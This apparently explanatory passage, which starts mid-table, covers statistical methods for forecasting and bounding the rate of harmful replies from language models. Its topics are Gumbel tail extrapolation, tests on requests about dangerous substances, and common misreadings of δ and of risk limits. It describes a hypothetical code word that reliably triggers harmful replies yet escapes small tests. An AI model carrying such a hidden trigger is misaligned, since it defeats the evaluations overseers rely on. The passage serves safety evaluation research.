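| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The last two rows are forecasts that assume the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions. No distribution-free bound could justify these forecasts. If one query in 100,000 contains a code word that always triggers a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the other queries may not reveal it.

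Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

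Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The tests that sampled replies instead needed 100 to 500 attempts per query. The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. These forecasts therefore cannot replace a bound with a known failure probability, though one that predicts serious failures is still a good reason to delay a launch.

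A large deployment can be risky even when each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses estimates for individual queries to predict the risk from unseen ones. The paper tests these forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Paraphrases of one query are likely to produce similar results, so this test is weaker than one on 7,725 unrelated queries.

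### When people misread the result

A limit of 7.5% on harmful replies applies to the population, not to each user. If 5% of users write in a language the model handles badly and always get harmful replies, the prompt can still meet the limit. Zollo and colleagues suggest that future work could identify the individuals most likely to exceed the limit.

People can also mistake δ for the share of bad replies. If the chatbot owner lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.01, the maximum number of toxic replies allowed in a sample of 500 falls from 27 to 23. A prompt that passes at both values of δ gives the same replies in either case. To demand safer replies, the owner has to change the risk limit or the quantile level.

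More than 5% of approved prompts can be unsafe even when δ = 0.05. Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 prompts for separate products, each at this δ. If 900 have a risk just above the limit, about 45 of them will pass by luck. If half of the 100 safe prompts also pass, about 47% of the approved prompts will be unsafe, even though every test met its guarantee. Retesting the approved prompts on fresh queries would leave about two unsafe prompts and 25 safe ones, if half of the safe ones pass again.
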